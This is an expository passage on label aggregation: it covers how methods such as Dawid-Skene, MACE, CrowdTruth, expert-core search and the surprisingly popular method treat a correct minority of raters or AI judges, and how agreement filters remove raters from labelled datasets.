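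Testing only disputed questions exaggerates differences between raters. In the example, the three are right on six of the ten questions but would score zero. A random sample gives a fairer estimate of overall accuracy and can also uncover questions on which everyone is wrong. Five questions drawn at random would include at least one disputed question about 98% of the time. Organisers can use disputed questions to find out which side is right and random ones to estimate each rater's overall accuracy. Both methods require answers from a source other than the raters.

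How organisers use the gold answers also matters, because a small set can be far more useful for grading contributors directly than as extra data for the model. Suppose organisers establish the answer to one disputed question and enter it into the model as a fixed label. The three then match 90% of the model's labels and the two match 70%, so the three still prevail on the other three disputed questions. Berti-Equille found much the same with the AI agents. Fixing the correct answers to between 1% and 20% of the MMLU questions changed accuracy on the rest by at most 0.1 percentage points. Using 20 known answers to choose the single best agent gave an accuracy of 80.5%, higher than any method of combining the agents.

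### MACE and CrowdTruth

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is a model that Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013 to allow for raters who do not try. It assumes that a rater either gives the correct answer or ignores the question and answers out of habit. Paun and colleagues set out the model in full. If a rater's credibility is θ, and ε(a) is the probability that they choose answer a when they are not trying, then the probability of answer a is

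θ + (1 − θ) × ε(a) if a is correct, and (1 − θ) × ε(a) if it is not.

A rater who always clicks "yes" has a θ near 0 and an ε("yes") near 1, so their answers have almost no effect on the labels. MACE describes spam well. In the online game, it gave zero credibility to a self-confessed spammer who nearly always chose the same label.

MACE has no separate category for a rater who disagrees because they know more. If the labels in the five-rater example come from the other three raters, each of the two experts appears to be right 60% of the time. With habitual answers split evenly between "yes" and "no", that implies θ = 0.2, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. MACE would therefore treat the experts as trying on one question in five and guessing on the rest. The damage is limited because a vote under MACE never counts against the answer it supports, as it can under Dawid-Skene. If the two experts had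 disagreed with the other three on eight of the ten questions, they would appear to be right only 20% of the time, and Dawid-Skene would count each of their votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

CrowdTruth is a set of measures for tasks on which careful people may disagree. Its worker score multiplies two measures of agreement: how closely a rater's answers match everyone else's combined answers to the same items, and how closely they match each other rater's answers individually. Both measures give less weight to items that divide the raters, since those items may be ambiguous. Organisers use the scores to weight the raters, and recalculate until the scores settle.

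In the five-rater example, where identical answers have a similarity of 1 and opposite answers 0, the first round gives each of the two experts a score of about 0.72 and each of the other three raters about 0.84. Without the adjustment for ambiguity, the scores would be 0.51 and 0.71. The adjustment therefore makes the organisers less likely to remove the experts. But it does so by treating the disputed questions as unclear, when they have definite answers that the experts know, so the experts get little credit for being right.

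### Searching for a small group of experts

Two other methods assume that most of the pool may be wrong. They look for a few people who agree with one another more often than chance would explain.

Li, Baba and Kashima proposed the first of these methods in 2017. The organisers combine several questions into a bundle, called a hyper question, and two raters agree on the bundle only if their answers match on every question in it. Suppose each question has five options. Two people who guess agree on one question 20% of the time, but on a bundle of five only once in 3,125 times. Two experts who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are random, agree on one question 65% of the time and on the whole bundle about 12% of the time. Bundling therefore makes two experts about 360 times as likely to agree as two guessers, up from about 3 times on a single question. The organisers find the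 most common answer to each of many random bundles, split those answers back into votes on single questions, and take the majority vote on each question.

Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019), in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, proposed the second method, which extracts an "expert core". It gives each pair of raters a link, which is stronger the less likely the two would be to agree so often if they agreed only at the pool's average rate. It then repeatedly removes the rater whose links to the remaining raters have the lowest total. Of all the groups left along the way, the expert core is the one whose most weakly linked member has the highest total.

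They can then take a majority vote within the core, or use a rule called Top-2. Top-2 starts with the last two raters left after the removals and accepts their answer where they agree. Where they disagree, it adds the removed raters back, starting with the most recently removed, until two raters give the same answer.

Kawase and colleagues first simulated 100 raters answering 50 questions with five options each. When four raters were experts who were right 80% of the time and the rest guessed, majority voting was right 37% of the time, bundles 81%, the majority of the core 78% and Top-2 96%. With six such experts, the majority of the core did best, at 98%. With only two experts, each right 70% of the time, Top-2 was right 52% of the time and every other method was below 30%.

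They also used six sets of specialist questions that Li, Baba and Kashima had put to between 36 and 111 workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. The table gives the percentage of questions that each method answered correctly.

| Subject | Questions | Majority vote | Bundles of five | Majority of the core | Top-2 | Best single worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 24 | 63 | 70 | 67 | 75 | 79 |
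| English | 30 | 47 | 54 | 40 | 73 | 70 |
| IT | 25 | 76 | 83 | 76 | 80 | 84 |
| Medicine | 36 | 67 | 85 | 97 | 94 | 92 |
| Pokémon | 20 | 65 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Science | 20 | 55 | 61 | 65 | 90 | 85 |

Top-2 beat majority voting on all six sets. On three of them it also beat the best single worker, whom organisers could not have identified without knowing the correct answers. This is good evidence that workers' answers alone can sometimes reveal an informed minority. However, the sets are small, and every worker answered every question, which is unusual in crowdsourcing. On the English questions, a majority vote of the supposed experts also did worse than a majority vote of all workers.

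Both methods assume that experts agree with one another more than non-experts do. The proof that the core is very unlikely to include a non-expert also assumes that non-experts guess independently and at random. Its formula requires about 22 million questions for 20 raters, experts who are 80% accurate, five options and a 5% risk of failure. The simulations show that far fewer can be enough, but only when non-experts guess at random. Kawase and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts may not answer completely at random.

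A shared misconception can make both methods fail. In the five-rater example, the three misled raters give identical answers to every bundle and win each vote by three to two. They also form the expert core, because each of them agrees perfectly with two other raters, while each real expert agrees perfectly with only one.

The misconception can lead the procedure to remove the experts even if it covers only a minority of the questions. Suppose four experts and 96 non-experts answer 50 five-option questions. On ten of these, all the non-experts hold the same false belief, and on the other 40 they guess. Two non-experts agree on about 36% of the questions, far below the 65% for two experts. But each non-expert has 95 other non-experts to agree with, while each expert has only three other experts. The links of a typical non-expert add up to roughly 90, and those of a typical expert to less than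 40, so the procedure removes the experts first. The experts' rate of agreement must therefore exceed the non-experts' by enough to make up for the experts' small number.

### Correlated errors among AI judges

AI developers often have several language models judge the same item. One way to express the loss from their shared mistakes is the effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

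where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The nine judges in Kohli's study were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Dawid-Skene did not recover the loss: compared with majority voting, it was 1.3 percentage points worse on one dataset, 0.8 points better on another and about the same on two more.

More capable judges can make more correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of responses. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

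One response is to model the correlations between judges' votes. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give an example with three judges, two of which nearly always vote alike. When those two split on an item and the third votes "yes", a model that assumes the judges err independently gives "yes" a 97% probability, even with every judge's exact error rates. The true probability is 4%, because this combination of votes is 25 times more likely when the answer is "no". They also prove that in some cases adding judges never removes this kind of error. On three real tasks, their best model beat weighted voting by 7 or 8 percentage points, reaching 90% rather than 82% when judging whether a passage answered a question.

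A simpler response is to give each group of similar agents roughly one vote, as Shapley and Grofman suggested for blocs of voters. Berti-Equille grouped agents either by their underlying models or by how often they gave the same answer. Accuracy rose from 62% to about 72% on the MMLU questions and by 3 points on a larger set of 10,000. This method would correct the problem in the five-rater example because the three raters would share one vote.

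The same correction usually reduces accuracy when the largest group is the most accurate. Berti-Equille formed hundreds of smaller pools from the 13 agents. Among the randomly chosen pools, discounting groups by their underlying model reduced MMLU accuracy in 84% of those whose largest group was the most accurate and improved it in 98% of the others. She tried two statistics that might distinguish the two kinds of pool without known answers, but neither did much better than chance in any of her four tests.

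The amount of correlation can be misleading too. Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels so that the majority was wrong on pairs where a subgroup of judges shared a bias towards responses in a particular position. This lowered the measured correlation from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the ten judges look more independent. Yet when they kept only pairs on which at least three-quarters of the judges agreed, 21% of the labels were wrong. Discounting correlated judges raised this to 24%, while counting only support from outside the biased subgroup lowered it to 19%. They recommend testing voting rules on a small set of trusted answers before choosing one. With 100 such answers for each of eight fact-checking datasets, their procedure chose plain majority voting every time.

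## Experiments that look for a correct minority

Dawid-Skene, MACE and the search for an expert core use only the contributors' answers. Organisers can also ask people how confident they are, or how they expect others to answer. Confidence is a poor guide to who is right when most people are wrong. People's expectations of others' answers are more useful, because someone who knows an uncommon fact often knows it is uncommon, while people who share a mistake tend to think nearly everyone agrees with them.

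### Why confidence does not reveal the minority

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) tested whether confidence identifies the better answer. Koriat paired people who had separately answered the same two-choice questions, then took the more confident member's answer to each question, after adjusting for differences in people's general confidence. In one experiment, 38 people judged which of two displays contained an odd item. The more confident answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the more accurate member of each pair.

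Koriat then asked people which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and many of the questions were chosen to mislead. On questions that most people got right, the more confident member of each pair of people was right 85.9% of the time and the better member 82.5%. On questions that most people got wrong, the more confident member was right only 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the better member. The less confident member was right 31.9% of the time on these questions, but an organiser can't tell when to choose that person's answer without knowing which questions are misleading.

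Koriat's explanation is that people feel confident when the cues that come to mind support the same answer. Most people draw on the same cues, so they are more confident when their answer is common, even if they have never seen anyone else's. If two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

These students had ordinary biases, so better reasoners might have done better. But Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proved in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* that votes and confidences cannot always identify the correct answer, even with an unlimited number of people who all calculate their confidence correctly.

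Their example uses two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't; Harrisburg is) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The table gives the numbers in their model and the average predictions that follow from them.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Probability of "yes" from common knowledge alone | 58% | 33% |
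| Share voting "yes" if "yes" were correct | 95% | 67% |
| Share voting "yes" if "no" were correct | 67% | 17% |
| Share who actually vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |

The votes and confidences are identical for the two questions, so any rule based only on them must get one question wrong. But when people predict the votes, they overestimate the number of "yes" votes for Philadelphia and underestimate it for Columbia.

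### The surprisingly popular method

Prelec and colleagues turned this difference into a method. Organisers ask each person for an answer and for a forecast of how the others will answer (a meta-prediction). They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more common than people predicted.

To explain why this should work, Prelec and colleagues compare each person's evidence to the toss of a biased coin. If Philadelphia is not the capital, the coin comes up "yes" 60% of the time, because many people know only that it is a large and famous city. If Philadelphia were the capital, the coin would come up "yes" 90% of the time. Everyone knows both percentages, but nobody knows which coin is in use. A person who thinks that Philadelphia is the capital with probability q will therefore predict a "yes" vote of

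0.9 × q + 0.6 × (1 − q)

which always lies between 60% and 90%. In a large group the actual "yes" vote is 60%, so it falls short of the average prediction. "No" is surprisingly popular, although only 40% chose it.

Suppose people think both answers equally likely before they toss. Those who get "yes" then put the probability that Philadelphia is the capital at 60% and predict a "yes" vote of 78%. Those who get "no" put it at 20% and predict 66%. The average prediction is about 73%, but only 60% actually vote "yes", so the method correctly chooses "no". If Philadelphia really were the capital, 90% would vote "yes" against an average prediction of about 77%, and the method would correctly choose "yes". In effect, "yes" needs more than 75% of the votes to win, instead of 50%. This threshold follows from the predictions, so the organisers don't have to set it or know the coins' odds.

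The general proof for two answers follows the same reasoning. The correct answer gets more votes than it would if it were wrong, because evidence for an answer is more common when the answer is true. Each person's prediction is a mixture of the actual vote and the vote that would have occurred if the other answer were correct, so the average prediction for the correct answer is too low unless everyone is certain of the truth. The proof assumes a very large group whose members understand how the evidence is distributed, and whose private evidence is independent once the truth is fixed. The result is the same if people instead simply predict the vote under whichever answer they think more likely.

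With three or more answers, several can be more common than predicted. Prelec and colleagues then give each answer k the score

V(k) = f(k) × Σ p(i | k) / p(k | i)

where f(k) is the share of people who chose k, and p(i | k) is the share that those people expect to choose i. The sum runs over all the answers, including k itself. In the coin example, "yes" scores 0.6 × (1 + 0.22/0.66) = 0.8, and "no" scores 0.4 × (1 + 0.66/0.22) = 1.6. The ratio of 2 to 1 is informative in itself, because the people who voted "no" give the truth a probability of 80% and the people who voted "yes" give it 40%. The predictions therefore show who is better informed as well as which answer is right, and no one needs an answer key. This works only if the people who choose an answer think it more probable than everyone else does.

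### Tests with known answers

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items. Three groups of 32 to 51 people judged whether the largest city in each US state was its capital. Another 39 people, recruited online, judged 80 general-knowledge statements. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether skin lesions in 80 images were malignant, and 20 art professionals and 20 students with no training in art estimated the prices of 90 modern artworks.

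Across all items, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. On the items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though the latter difference could be due to chance.

The gain varied widely by subject. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, even though Prelec and colleagues had picked the general-knowledge statements so that the majority would get about half of them wrong. The gain on general knowledge was probably smaller because the online workers' predictions carried little information. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the statements, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. When people predict an even split, the surprisingly popular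 answer is the same as the majority answer.

Both sets contained far more trick questions than an ordinary labelling project would, so these percentages probably overstate what an organiser would gain in routine work. The art study better shows how a majority can go wrong without trick questions. People know that most artworks sell for less than $30,000, so someone who doesn't recognise a work can reasonably guess a low price, but a vote counts this shared belief once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, while the majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. An organiser who kept only majority answers would have discarded most of the correct judgements about such works. The surprisingly popular method corrected the bias by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about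 25%.

### Using meta-predictions to weight people

The original method chooses an answer but doesn't give a probability. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, proposed a weighted average of people's probabilities instead. Each person states a probability P and predicts the average probability M that the others will state. The person's weight is

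w_i = |P_i − M_i| / Σ |P_j − M_j|

so those who expect to differ most from the others count for most. This is nearly the reverse of outlier removal. The justification is that, under the model's assumptions, the gap between P and M is proportional to how far someone's private evidence has moved them from common knowledge.

In the coin example, a "yes" voter gives a 60% probability that Philadelphia is the capital and expects the average answer to be 51.2%. A "no" voter gives 20% and expects an average of 46.4%. The gaps between the voters' own answers and the averages they expect are 8.8 and 26.4 points, so each "no" voter gets three times the weight of a "yes" voter. The simple average of everyone's probabilities is 44%, while the weighted average is 33%, which is closer to the truth.

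Martinie and colleagues tested the formula on 500 true-or-false science statements from American school worksheets, in five levels of difficulty. They analysed answers from 459 online workers, who each judged 100 statements. They scored forecasts from 0 to 100 using squared error, and pushed the weighted average further towards 0% or 100% with an adjustment fixed in advance. This version scored 6.2 points higher than a simple average with the same adjustment (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 7.6). It also scored 3.4 points higher than a rival method that uses meta-predictions to shift the average without reweighting people. It beat every rival at the four harder levels, but did not beat all of them on the easiest statements, where most people already knew the answer.

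A weakness of the weights is that a person who is sure of something false and knows that everyone else disagrees also has a large gap between P and M. The formula improves forecasts only if such people are rarer, or less extreme, than those who have good reason to disagree.

The same team later revised the surprisingly popular method because the original doesn't always give better-informed people more influence. The new version, described in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022), compares the average probability people give with the average they expected. In the coin example, people give "yes" an average probability of 44% but expect an average of about 49%, so the method chooses "no". On 500 problems, the new version outperformed the original, and people who were right more often on similar problems had more influence on its decisions.

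Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, generalised the idea to any finite number of answers. Their procedure works out what the average belief would be under each possible answer and then checks which of these matches the actual average. With two answers, it needs meta-predictions from only two people whose beliefs differ. Let x be the average probability of "yes" if "yes" is correct, and y the average if "no" is correct. The two kinds of voter in the coin example then supply two equations:

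0.6x + 0.4y = 0.512
0.2x + 0.8y = 0.464

The solution is x = 0.56 and y = 0.44. The actual average is 0.44, so "no" is correct. With four possible answers, the organisers need four people with sufficiently different beliefs, though in practice they would use many more and fit the equations by regression.

Chen and colleagues tried this on the prices of 20 NFT artworks, digital works whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain. Each of 199 participants in Singapore judged ten of them. For each one, they divided 100% probability among four price ranges, then predicted the average division. The procedure was off by 1.25 price ranges on average, compared with 1.50 for choosing the range with the highest average probability. The difference was just significant at the usual threshold in one statistical test and not significant in another. The procedure was right about only five of the 20 artworks,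 compared with three for the simpler rule, and it was wrong about all four in the top price range.

To compare their procedure directly with the surprisingly popular method, Chen and colleagues merged the price ranges into two, low and high. Their procedure was right on 12 of the 20 items. The surprisingly popular method was right on ten, the number expected from tossing a coin. This is weak evidence for either method. The participants may have known too little about NFT prices for any way of combining their beliefs to work well.

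### Predicting games and elections

Forecasts are a harder test because nobody in the pool knows the answer yet. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) report three studies in which people picked winners, stated their confidence and estimated how many others would agree. The table gives the percentage of outcomes each method predicted correctly.

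| Events | Contributors | Majority vote | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | All students | 53.9 | 55.6 | 51.4 |
| 216 American football games | Top fifth on a football quiz | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 |
| 110 US election races | All online workers | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| 110 US election races | Self-described experts | 77.3 | 76.4 | 71.8 |
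| 110 US election races | Perfect score on a politics quiz | 79.6 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly members of basketball and betting forums | 65.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 |

The surprisingly popular method came first in all three groups with demonstrated knowledge, but it beat the majority vote by only 2.5 football games, 3.5 races and 6.5 basketball games, with ties counting as half, and margins this small could easily be luck. The method did worse than the majority vote among the students, and much worse among people who merely called themselves extremely knowledgeable. An earlier study of football predictions by Lee and colleagues also found that it did worse than a majority vote among self-described experts. In all three newer studies, the statistical forecasts published by the website FiveThirtyEight beat every way of pooling the participants' predictions.

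Rutchick and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more because they know more about what other people know. Another reason for the small gains is that nobody can know the result of a game in advance the way some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. An expert may have a slightly better idea of which team is stronger, but the weaker team still often wins. Prelec and colleagues claim only that their method finds the best answer given the evidence that people have, so they recommend asking whether an event is more likely than not "given current evidence".

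### When meta-predictions mislead

The method's result depends heavily on what the mistaken majority expects. Suppose the ten people in the *Gift* example answer yes or no to whether the word means "present". The eight who say yes predict that 10% of the pool will say no, and the two German speakers predict 20%. The average prediction for "no" is 12%, but the actual share is 20%, so the method correctly chooses "no".

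If the eight had predicted that 25% would say no, the average prediction would have exceeded 20% and the method would have chosen "yes". The same would have happened if they had predicted an even split, as people tend to do when they find the task too hard. The method would also choose "yes" if the German speakers forgot how unusual their knowledge is and expected 70% of the pool to say no, because the average would rise to 22%.

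The method therefore works best against errors that people know are common. Someone who relies on Philadelphia's fame expects others to do the same. But if eight people have all read the same mistaken article and each believes that few others have seen it, they will expect less agreement than there is, and their error will look surprisingly popular. Chen and colleagues say their procedure has a similar limit. It allows for some correlation between people's evidence, but would not suit a political question on which everyone relies on the same few unreliable news sources.

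Real predictions can also overturn a correct majority. If 85% of people give the right answer but on average expect 90% to do so, the wrong answer is "surprisingly popular", with 15% of the vote against an expected 10%. Ideal reasoners would not make this mistake, but organisers cannot assume that their contributors reason ideally.

Small panels add random error. In the coin example, the method chooses the correct answer, "no", as long as fewer than 75% of the panel vote "yes". This happens about 83% of the time with ten people and about 96% with 30. A majority vote, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be right 27% of the time with ten people and only 14% with 30, because a larger panel is more likely to have the same misleading majority as the population. A small panel may also contain nobody who knows the answer. If one person in 20 knows it, a random panel of ten will include nobody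 who does about 60% of the time. Small studies are also unreliable for judging the method. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues with 30 people and 50 questions, only about 40% of the studies found a statistically significant advantage over majority voting, even though the simulated people reasoned perfectly.

A small panel is also easy to manipulate. Suppose nine people answer correctly and each predicts that 10% of the panel will choose the wrong answer. The tenth person chooses it and claims to expect that nobody will. The average prediction is then 9% and the actual share is 10%, so the wrong answer wins because it is more popular than predicted.

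Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a payment rule called the Bayesian truth serum. It pays people for accurate predictions and for their own answer, using the logarithm of the ratio of that answer's actual share to its predicted share. In the *Gift* example, each German speaker would earn about 0.5 for their answer, while each of the others would lose about 0.1. An agreement score would rank the German speakers below the others. In theory, honest answers earn the most, but someone who cares more about the result than the payment could still answer dishonestly.

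### What happens when people see the others' answers

All these methods need people to answer independently. Some organisers instead show everyone the group's answers and let them revise their own, as in the Delphi technique, which consults experts in anonymous rounds. Earlier experiments have shown that many people switch answers when most others disagree with them. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* (Girard, Pavlov and Wilson, 2016) examined whether a correct minority can instead persuade the others.

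Fifty-two students answered each of five questions ten times. Between rounds, they saw how other members of their group had answered, without names or reasons. A correct answer earned 10 tokens, "I am not sure" earned 6 and a wrong answer earned nothing, so students earned more by admitting they were unsure than by guessing wrong.

| Question | Right in round 1 | Wrong in round 1 | Right in round 10 |
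|---|---|---|---|
| A puzzle about how fast machines work | 41% | 35% | 60% |
| A logic puzzle about which cards to turn over | 25% | 46% | 27% |
| The name of a film character | 37% | 8% | 78% |
| Whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | 41% | 27% | 59% |
| Whether a picture has more black or white dots | 25% | 16% | 82% |

The card puzzle and the dots question began with the same share of correct answers. On the dots question, most of the other students were unsure, and the correct answer spread. On the card puzzle, nearly half the group had confidently chosen the wrong answer, and after ten rounds the correct minority had hardly grown. The comparison is not quite fair, because the students knew the researchers had told someone in the group the answer to the dots question, which gave them a good reason to follow the others.

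Students in the correct minority mostly kept their answers, and those who were right in the first round were right about 90% of the time in later rounds. About half of the students who began unsure were right by the end, compared with about a quarter of those who began with a wrong answer. The main obstacle was therefore that confident people did not learn from the minority. The students had no way to explain their answers, and explanations might have helped on the logic puzzles. Girard and colleagues had no comparison group that answered repeatedly without seeing other students' answers, so some of the changes may have come from having more time to think.

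Different students also fell for different questions. Those who got both logic puzzles wrong in the first round did slightly better across the experiment than those who got both right, which is another reason not to remove someone over a single answer.

Organisers who want to use meta-predictions should collect them before revealing any answers. Once people have seen how the group voted, they can predict the vote exactly, and no answer will be surprisingly popular. Organisers should also collect meta-predictions before filtering contributors by agreement, since an answer cannot be surprisingly popular once its supporters have been removed.

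### Rankings and language models

Predicting what percentage of people will choose each answer is hard, and it becomes impractical with more than a few options. Four items, for example, can be ranked in 24 ways. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, therefore asked people to predict only which ranking would be most common. They recruited 720 online workers to rank countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by price, and collected 20 responses to each of 60 questions in each of six formats.

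The workers' own top choices were wrong about 75% of the time, no better than picking one of the four items at random. Their predictions of the most common answer were about as poor. Combining the choices with the predictions gave significantly fewer errors, and the version with full rankings and full predictions beat six standard voting rules that ignored the predictions. Adding detail to the predictions helped more than adding detail to the votes. Hosseini and colleagues converted the predicted orders into percentages using settings tuned on 15 of the 60 questions, and their averages include those 15, which may slightly overstate the method's accuracy. The format would suit raters who rank AI responses for factual accuracy, but a tone of voice would not be correct just because it was surprisingly popular.

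The surprisingly popular method can give worse results than majority voting when language models replace people. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to groups of models. Instead of asking the models to predict each other's answers, it used their answers to many questions to calculate how often one model gives a particular answer when another does. In a simulation of 10,000 two-choice questions, four models had accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% and made their mistakes independently. Majority voting was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular method 79.9%.

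One of their examples shows why. Two models are always right and two guess at random. When both guessers choose the wrong answer, the vote is two against two. The accurate models always agree, so each one's answer is predictable from the other's, and this raises the expected vote for the correct answer to 2.33. The expected vote for the wrong answer is only 1.67. Since the wrong answer gets two votes, the method counts it as surprisingly popular and so penalises the accurate models for agreeing.

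Ai and colleagues therefore reversed the calculation and worked out the expected votes as if each model had given a different answer. This inverse version was right 90.5% of the time in the simulation. With four real models from 2024, it raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.3% on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons between AI responses, and from 89.3% to 90.0% on the MMLU test. On the MMLU questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong answer, the inverse version was right only 18.7% of the time and majority voting 17.2%. Weighting the models by accuracies estimated from their patterns of agreement gave the right answer to 24.8% of these questions.

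The inverse version helps when models that usually agree do so because they are accurate. If the two models in the example always agreed because they shared a mistake, the pattern of agreement would be the same, but the inverse version would choose the wrong answer in a tied vote and the original would choose the right one. Ai and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every model does at least as well as chance and that models err independently. Where those assumptions may not hold, choosing between the two versions again requires some known answers.

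## Which raters the filters remove from labelled datasets

Organisers of labelled datasets often delete the answers they reject, which makes it hard to find out whom their filters removed. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues considered 22 datasets for testing spam filters but could use only two. Most of the others had no record of spammers or had lost it, and a few had removed just one rater. In the two usable datasets, the filters caught few spammers and soon began to remove honest raters who disagreed with the rest. But the disagreements were mostly matters of opinion, and there is very little evidence on whether filters remove better-informed raters.

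### Three filters and 59 known spammers

In the first dataset, 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale. In the second, 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, answered 16 questions about their experiences there. The organisers identified 19 spammers in the first group and 40 in the second. They used attention checks, manual review and data such as completion times as well as the answers, but they may still have misjudged some people.

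Fleisig and colleagues scored every rater with MACE, CrowdTruth and average kappa, three measures that use only the raters' answers, and then removed increasing numbers of the lowest scorers. A filter was correct about a person if it removed a spammer or kept an honest rater. A filter that removes nobody is therefore correct for 85% of the first group and 81% of the second. To do better, a filter must remove more spammers than honest raters.

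On the worker survey, at least half of the people each filter removed were honest, whatever the cutoff. On the chatbot ratings, MACE and kappa did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters, while CrowdTruth soon did worse. The best results came from removing the lowest-scoring 2% to 4%. In a group of 123, that is at most five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers remained.

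Fleisig and colleagues also compared the average answer to each question after filtering with the average among honest raters alone. Removing spammers should narrow the gap between the two averages. On the worker survey, the gap changed little until the filters had removed about 5% of raters, and then it grew. On the chatbot ratings, CrowdTruth widened the gap much sooner.

The gap grows because these filters tend to remove people whose answers are far from the average. Suppose 20 honest people rate a conversation, 15 as safe (0) and five as unsafe (1), for an average of 0.25. If a filter removes three of the five who rated it unsafe, the average falls to about 0.12 and the conversation looks about half as risky. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters on tasks where the spread of opinion matters.

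Some projects remove far more. For *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026), raters judged computer-generated images of people wearing chosen clothes. The organisers excluded anyone who failed simple test questions, gave the same answer to more than 80% of tasks or disagreed with the majority on more than 60%. This cut the number of ratings by 58%, from 1,149,144 to 480,412. The organisers then dropped questionnaires on which the remaining raters disagreed too much, which left 431,800 ratings.

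Average agreement rose from 0.29 to 0.55 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Removing people who disagree raises agreement even when they are right, so the increase does not show that the ratings became more accurate. Many of the people removed may well have been careless, but the project reports only the combined effect of its three rules, so readers cannot tell how many were removed for disagreeing.

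Agreement filters can also remove AI raters. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a dataset about how long situations last, combined labels from people and language models. Its organisers filtered the human answers to reach "substantial" agreement and used MACE to weight the people who remained. They also excluded two models, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-5 mini, because they agreed too little with the other models.

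### Spammers who always give the same answer

Most of the real spammers answered much like honest raters. The ones who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, which is the quickest way to get through a paid task. This made them less random than honest raters, whose answers changed with the question.

Agreement scores can favour raters who give the same answer every time without reading the conversations. Suppose 70% of honest raters call each conversation safe, but which raters do so varies from one conversation to the next. Two honest raters then agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of conversations. A spammer who always clicks "safe" agrees with each of them on 70%, and so looks more reliable than they do.

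To test this, Fleisig and colleagues replaced the real spammers with simulated ones. Some answered at random and others always gave the most common answer in the dataset. The table shows which filters did better than removing nobody.

| Spammers | Chatbot ratings | Worker survey |
|---|---|---|
| Real | MACE and kappa, if they removed few people | None |
| Simulated, answering at random | All three | All three |
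| Simulated, always giving the most common answer | MACE only, with no mistakes | None |

The filters therefore work best against random clicking, but the identifiable spammers did not click randomly. MACE estimates each rater's habits separately, so it can recognise someone who always gives the same answer. But it failed on the worker survey because the same answer was the most common one on most questions, so a spammer who always gave that answer seemed right nearly every time.

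The result for kappa is harder to explain. A rater who gives every item the same answer has a kappa of exactly 0 with any rater whose answers vary, so kappa should give such spammers low scores. But kappa is undefined when two raters both give that same answer to every item, and the result may depend on how the software handled those pairs.

### Comparing raters with themselves

A consistency filter checks whether each rater's answers agree with one another, for example by asking the same question twice. In the *Gift* example, all ten people would probably repeat their translation, so the filter would keep the two German speakers, whom an agreement filter would remove. It would also keep the other eight, without showing who was right, and it would keep a spammer who always clicks the same button.

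In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) tested a way to filter out inconsistent raters without repeating questions. They showed a language model ten of a rater's judgements about whether comments were offensive, then had it predict the rater's other judgements. If the predictions were poor, they treated the rater as inconsistent and removed them. At their preferred cutoff, they kept about 70% of raters in one dataset and 55% in another.

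This filter and CrowdTruth flagged largely different people. Among raters flagged by at least one of the two, the share flagged by both was 35% to 40% in the first dataset and 16% to 20% in the second, depending on the language model. If two filters each flagged a random half of the raters, that share would be about 33%. Whether a rater is removed can therefore depend heavily on which filter the organisers choose.

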